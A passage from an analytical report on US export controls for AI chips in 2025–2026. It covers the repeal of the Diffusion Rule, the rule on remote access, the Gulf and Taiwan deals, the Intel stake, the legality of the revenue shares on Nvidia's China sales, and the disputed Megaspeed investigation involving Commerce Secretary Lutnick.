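Commerce had announced that it was rescinding the rule but published no regulation repealing it, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to examine what Commerce had done. In its decision of 12 May 2026, summarised by Pillsbury (2026), the office found that Kessler's order was itself a rule, because it suspended legal requirements for everyone they covered. Commerce should therefore have sent the order to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

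The government had told exporters in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule was still law, and the government has five years to bring a case over a breach of export controls. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised companies to keep checking their sales against the rule. A company that had relied on the press release would have had a good defence.

### The draft of March 2026 and the rule of November 2026

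BIS sent Commerce's first attempt at a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In between, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce officials had drafted a requirement for American permission for virtually all AI chip exports.

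The draft had no national caps, and its requirements grew with the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a quick review. Larger buyers would need clearance from Commerce before they could apply for a licence, and might have to accept inspections. Above 200,000 chips for one company in one country, the host government would have to give security assurances and make "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. TrendForce noted that the draft did not specify how much investment would count as matching.

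Commerce denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The draft was harsher than the Diffusion Rule in one respect, because it would have applied to the 18 partner countries that Biden had largely exempted. An administration official told Bloomberg that the proposal had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The government gave no further explanation for withdrawing it.

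The formal repeal came in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the government's first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing.

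BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Sales there to qualifying American-owned companies are exempt if the seller reports them. Separately, data centres in any country need a licence to provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

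That second requirement was a large change. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under BIS's 2009 advice on renting out computing power, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The Diffusion Rule had partly addressed this by limiting who could rent trusted operators' chips to train the most advanced models.

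The November rule is narrower than Biden's and requires no new paperwork from most of the middle group. But a smuggler who leaves Malaysia can try a country that is not on the list, a weakness Biden's officials had tried to avoid. The limit on remote access is harder to avoid by moving because it applies worldwide.

It is unclear how much of the rule was Lutnick's. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule and reports to him, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

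### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced AI chips since 2023. Ending the Diffusion Rule kept that requirement but removed the prospect of a cap. Trump visited both countries the week Commerce announced the rescission.

In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for G42, an Emirati AI company, to build an AI campus with five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Biden's default cap for the whole country had been about 50,000 H100s over three years. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new state-owned AI company, with 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

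Lutnick set out his terms for such deals at the Washington gala in June 2025, in remarks recorded by Washington AI Network. "The data center has to be operated by an approved operator," he said, meaning the large American cloud companies and smaller American firms that applied. American companies also had to run the cloud service through which customers used the chips. Requiring American operators is a stronger safeguard than a promise from the buyer, because an American operator knows who its customers are and can lose its business at home if it breaks the rules.

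Licences came more slowly and for far fewer chips. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 is more than twice as powerful as the H100, so either allowance alone would have exceeded the UAE's default cap under Biden. But 35,000 is only 7% of the chips the UAE had reportedly been promised each year. Commerce attached security and reporting requirements. According to Tom's Hardware, licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, to supply the UAE also required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar it spent on its own.

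Deliveries were further behind than licences, which only permit a sale. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, brought in under licences from the Biden administration. Trump's Commerce Department had since licensed it to ship nearly three times that amount in additional computing power.

Sacks argued that diversion from the Gulf was easy to prevent because the chips come in two-ton racks, which an inspector can count by visiting the data centre. He also thought that refusing to sell the chips would send Gulf money to Huawei. Counting racks is a good way to detect smuggling, but it doesn't show who is using the chips from abroad. The United States depends on the company running the cloud for that, so it matters how strictly Commerce applied Lutnick's condition when it licensed sales to G42 and Humain, neither of which is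 American. The licences did not necessarily break his terms, because an American company can operate chips that a Gulf company owns.

Tom's Hardware raised a different objection, that matching investment would double the price of the chips for foreign buyers. This overstates the cost, because the buyer owns what it invests in and may make a profit. The requirement still favours countries with large sovereign wealth funds. Kenya could not easily invest as much in Texas as it spends on data centres at home, and countries like Kenya are the most likely to find Huawei's terms attractive.

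In July 2025, Trump ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program, which was meant to reach more of these countries. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for a foreign market, and Commerce chooses which proposals to support after consulting other departments. The chosen groups get diplomatic help and priority for existing federal loans and guarantees.

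The programme is attractive because a health ministry could buy a working system from one group of suppliers, much as it could from a Chinese company. But the order provided no new money, and a chosen group still needs export licences. Nvidia and the large American cloud companies were already selling abroad without the programme, so its value depends on whether federal finance reaches buyers who could not otherwise pay.

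### Taiwan and the chip tariffs

Lutnick used the threat of tariffs to make similar investment deals with the governments of countries that export to the United States. Taiwan is the most important case for AI because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips.

Under the agreement announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and exempt some chips from any separate chip tariff. While a company is building a US plant, it could import up to two and a half times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit would fall to one and a half times its capacity. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a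 year could import 250,000 a year duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards.

The chip tariff was narrow at the time: Trump had just imposed 25% on a few advanced chips and exempted those bound for American data centres. Taiwan was mostly seeking protection from the much broader tariff Trump had threatened. Lutnick said companies that did not build in America would probably face a 100% tariff, and that he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.

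Five weeks later the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for part of the bargain. It ruled 6-3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law Trump had used for his general tariffs did not allow tariffs. The ruling applied to both the 20% rate on Taiwan and the 15% rate that replaced it. Trump turned to another law, under which a tariff lasts only 150 days unless Congress extends it. Lutnick could still threaten chip tariffs, which mattered most to TSMC, because they rest on a separate national security law.

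The investment pledge also survived, at least on paper. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) still counted Taiwan's $250 billion, along with $550 billion from Japan and $350 billion from South Korea. The US Investment Accelerator, a Commerce office that Trump created in March 2025, is mainly responsible for turning these pledges into projects. Commerce said the office had overseen negotiations for more than $500 billion in projects, but that figure doesn't show how much money has been spent.

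Supporters see the agreement as insurance against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. Plants in Arizona would keep some of that supply going. It is unclear how much of the investment is new, since Lutnick's total included $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025, before the agreement. Critics in Taiwan worried that moving plants abroad would give other countries less reason to defend the island. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that moving 40% of the supply chain was impossible.

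### The government's stake in Intel

Lutnick asked Intel for shares in the company. Intel is the main American-owned company that both designs and makes advanced processors, and it had fallen far behind TSMC. The Biden administration had awarded Intel large grants under the CHIPS Act to build factories, and Lutnick argued in August 2025 that taxpayers should get equity in return.

On 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of about $8.9 billion. The government paid with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for making secure military chips. Some of the shares stayed in escrow until Intel received the money from the chip programme. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if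 Intel gives up majority control of its factories.

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, giving the government an immediate paper gain of almost $1.9 billion. Including $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received, the public paid $11.1 billion, or about $25.60 a share, and profits at any higher price. By January 2026 the shares were trading above $40, which made the stake worth more than $17 billion.

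The gain is the best argument for the deal, because under the original terms the same money would have bought no shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had long wanted the public to share in the profits of subsidised companies, supported the deal. Senator Rand Paul called it a step towards socialism. Intel warned investors that having the American government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76% of its revenue.

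The government also gave up most of the conditions on the grants, a drawback that received less notice. Intel was to receive the money in stages as it built and equipped its factories. After the deal, it could collect the $5.7 billion without reaching those milestones. The government gained a share in Intel's profits but lost much of its power to make Intel build the factories, which had been the purpose of the grants. Intel still needed outside customers for those factories, and the government, now a shareholder, also licensed the exports of the companies most likely to become customers, including Nvidia. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel the following month, though it did not commit to having Intel make its chips.

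## Chip sales to China and the dispute over Megaspeed

Eleven days before Intel agreed to give the government shares, Trump confirmed a similar deal with Nvidia, under which the company could sell its H20 chip in China if it gave the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Commerce had stopped the sales four months earlier on national security grounds.

### The H20 and the 15% revenue share

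The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to send the H20 to China, and soon added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the chip for Chinese customers and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge. In mid-July the company said the government had promised to grant licences. It received none until August, after Huang met Trump at the White House.

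Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, accepted the same rate for its MI308 chip. On a $1 billion sale to a Chinese customer, Nvidia would have paid the US government $150 million and kept $850 million.

The government did not publish a procedure for making the payment. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the day after Trump's announcement that Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had issued no regulation requiring it. The company warned that a request for payment could expose it to lawsuits.

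### The H200 and the 25% tariff

When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, he raised the government's cut to 25%. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips of about the H200's level case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and a company could sell at most half as many of a chip to China as it had sold in the United States.

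Within a day, Trump had put a 25% tariff on a short list of advanced chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but a chip bound for China would have to enter the United States for testing, and US customs would charge the tariff on entry.

Nvidia would owe a tariff of $250 million on $1 billion of H200s if it declared them at their full sale price. But customs officers charge the tariff on the value at import, which can be lower than the final price when one part of a company sells to another. A declared value of $700 million would bring in only $175 million. Nvidia would also owe the tariff earlier than it would have owed the revenue share, because the tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, even if Beijing later turns them away. Importers can normally reclaim 99% of a duty when they re-export the goods, so the tariff would raise little money unless the government withheld that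 refund.

The government had neither an agency to collect the 15% share nor a law to cite for it, and a tariff provided both. The tariff also charged Nvidia for an import instead of an export, which was probably its main appeal to the government.

### Whether the payments were legal

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, but the government can still charge exporters for a service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge of only 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because that value bears little relation to what a ship costs a port. A 15% share of revenue from chip sales has the same defect, since it also depends on the value of the goods.

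If the payment was a tax, it raised a constitutional problem. Commerce could not easily call it a licence fee instead, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers, bans fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

The best defence of the arrangement was that Nvidia had agreed to pay. But Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China without the licence, so the payment looks very much like a price for the licence. The payment also undermined the reason for requiring a licence, because if the H20 endangered national security, giving the government 15% of the revenue did not reduce the danger. Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to challenge the arrangement, but both wanted the licences more than they wanted to keep the 15%.

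The tariff is easier to defend. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a national security provision that the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 left in place. In 1976 the Court let a president use the same section to charge fees on imported oil. It has also allowed general taxes on goods that are later exported, provided that the government does not tax them because they are being exported.

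It is doubtful that the chip tariff is general in that sense. Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, but the full tariff applies to an H200 that stops at a US laboratory on its way to China. A court that looked at the practical effect might treat the tariff as an export tax collected on import. It might also ask how a chip that spends a few days in the country threatens national security as an import. The government would have a reasonable chance of winning, given how much freedom courts have allowed presidents under section 232, but its case for the 15% would have been much weaker.

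### What the sales produced

The chips covered by the 15% revenue share brought in little revenue. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, of which the government could have claimed about $7.5 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, which would have made the government's share about $58.5 million. Both shares are calculated from sales, not taken from payment records.

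The Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. It discouraged H20 orders in August 2025. In January 2026 it reportedly told customs officers to keep H200s out, then cleared a first batch later that month. But Lutnick told senators in April that the government had still not let companies buy any.

The most detailed figures came from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who used a power in the 2018 export law to publish licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. This does not mean that BIS approved those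 requests or that the firms smuggled anything.

Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, together about a quarter of the total, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list does not by itself stop a company from buying American chips, and the department added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Their listing still makes the approvals harder to reconcile with Lutnick's promise at his confirmation hearing to stop China from using American tools to compete.

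The licences dated from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries were labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That supports Lutnick's testimony that Beijing was blocking the purchases, and suggests that the tariff had raised little or nothing from these licences, since Nvidia owes it only when chips enter the United States. At an illustrative price of $20,000 each, the approved chips would have been worth $17.6 billion, and a 25% tariff on all of them would have raised $4.4 billion.

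### Megaspeed before November 2026

Chinese companies could also get American computing power through other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from the Chinese games company 7Road, bought Nvidia chips and rented out access to them in South-East Asia. Renting to Chinese customers was lawful until the November 2026 rule on remote access. Investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed had moved chips to China without a licence, which was illegal.

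Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

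The reason Commerce stepped back is in dispute. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce halted its work after Nvidia's general counsel told investigators that senior Commerce officials had agreed to the halt. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had neither told anyone to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. Both accounts appear in a Taiwanese report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), the Justice Department had requested the pause.

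These accounts could all be true. Civil investigators often pause their work for prosecutors, and Nvidia's lawyer may have called them around the same time. But if the pause began before the Justice Department asked for it, it would need another explanation.

Even a proper pause would not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List. Officials can list a company because it poses a risk, without waiting for a criminal case. Prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

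### Three reported approvals from Trump

Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. They cite six unnamed sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them.

In May, according to these sources, the president and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Beijing denied the allegation. Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials then pressed Lutnick and BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler to act. One source said the two men "were refusing".

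The sources said Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, and the others present sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree, but said under his breath that he needed to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned of a trade war. Trump reportedly told them, "Let's get it done." Outside, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". Commerce had not acted when the report appeared six days later.

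Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce spokesperson, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. She did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

The sources may well have included people who wanted Lutnick to lose the argument. Bessent publicly confirmed the disagreement two days later, though not the scene in the Oval Office. He told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026).

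Lutnick had no formal veto, because additions to the Entity List need only a majority vote. State, Defense and Treasury together would have had three of the five votes. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule, which is presumably what Bessent meant by "the pen."

Bessent also said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision on the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 but more and faster memory. Bessent may have been thinking only of processing power, or of the newer Blackwell chips.

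It is also unclear how firm Trump's approvals were. One of the sources said that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change his mind about the limits. Persuading the president is a normal part of a cabinet secretary's job, but if Trump did not change his mind, Lutnick had ignored an instruction more than once. Trump said on 16 November that he would not replace Lutnick, which fits better with Trump having changed his mind.

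### The Entity List rule

BIS filed a rule on 23 November that added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, several of them Megaspeed businesses. BIS will normally refuse licences to sell to these companies. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out.

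One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country was still investigating Megaspeed and that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get round American controls.

Trump had planned to visit China with Lutnick for the APEC summit in the week before BIS filed the rule. Lutnick may have wanted to avoid provoking Beijing before the trip. That would explain a delay of a few weeks in November, but not one that had lasted since May.

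The rule partly answers the claim that Lutnick would never act, although it came 18 days after the meeting at which Trump reportedly gave his third approval. The earlier months of delay did little harm if Megaspeed never moved chips to China, but if it did, the listing came too late for the chips already there.

### Criticism from Congress and former staff

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 16 November that his department had resisted other agencies' warnings and let Chinese companies train models on American chips abroad. She also blamed the suspended investigation for "enabling Megaspeed to continue to acquire advanced AI chips", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). BIS's rule on remote access took effect three days later and dealt with much of her complaint about training abroad. Her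 claim about new chips needs more evidence, because the two departments say Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025. Megaspeed could have bought chips from resellers, but Cantwell was relying on press reports.

Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes CBS reporting that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips reaching China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, and that frustrated investigators, who blamed interference by Lutnick and others, began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. An earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), says former officials also described "chaos" and "micromanaging".

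Commerce and Justice had already defended their record in the joint statement of 17 November. They said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that Commerce's fines for export violations were 18 times those of the Biden years. They credited the Megaspeed investigation to the "excellent work" of Lutnick's department.

The numbers show that the government as a whole was pursuing smugglers. They are weaker evidence that Commerce was, because the Justice Department brings criminal charges and would have brought the same ones if frustrated investigators had gone to the FBI. The fines cover all kinds of export cases, not only those about AI chips. A better test would be how many chip investigations Commerce opened, closed and referred in 2025, and who made each decision.

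Nvidia's influence on the rules became a separate issue in December. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified that Commerce gave him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them. According to Kim, Teter also said he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Officials often consult companies about technical rules, and a badly drafted chip control can miss its target, but sharing drafts with the Chinese customers the rules are meant to restrict is much harder to justify. However, in summarising Teter's testimony, Kim may have left out qualifications that appear in the transcript.

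Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry gave it no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

### Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia

Critics also asked whether Lutnick had a reason to favour Nvidia. CBS News reported that they pointed to his friendship with Jensen Huang, his ties to Chinese companies, and the $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock held by Cantor Fitzgerald, which his sons now lead. House Democrats were examining whether the firm's interests had shaped his decisions on chip exports, according to *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026).

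The size of the holding does not show whether the firm would gain from a rise in the share price, because a brokerage may hold shares to trade with clients or to offset other positions. The figure also dates from before Lutnick took office. Investigators would need to know what the firm held in 2026, when he was reportedly resisting the controls.

His record as secretary is mixed on this point. Nvidia lost billions of dollars when the administration blocked the H20 two months after he took office, and Trump approved the H200. Lutnick's reported resistance over Megaspeed is more troubling because he was holding out against most of his colleagues. But he had argued publicly for selling chips to China and had a large stake in the trade truce, so he could have taken the same position without any financial motive. His family's firm could profit or lose from his department's decisions, which creates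 the appearance of a conflict of interest, but nobody has published evidence that this changed any decision.

### The position on 6 December 2026

Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him. On 2 December the committee announced a sworn interview for 17 December, which CNBC reported would take place behind closed doors. A Commerce spokesperson said that Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air". Trump told reporters the same day that Lutnick wanted to testify and would "do very well".

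That plan ended a day later, on 3 December, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick would testify voluntarily before the committee at a public hearing on the 17th. With no audible objection, senators still approved a motion from Thom Tillis, a Republican, that lets Scott issue a subpoena without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear.

On 6 December, Lutnick was still in office and the criminal investigation of Megaspeed was open. Senators were expected to ask him when he learned of the security warnings and why Commerce had not acted sooner.
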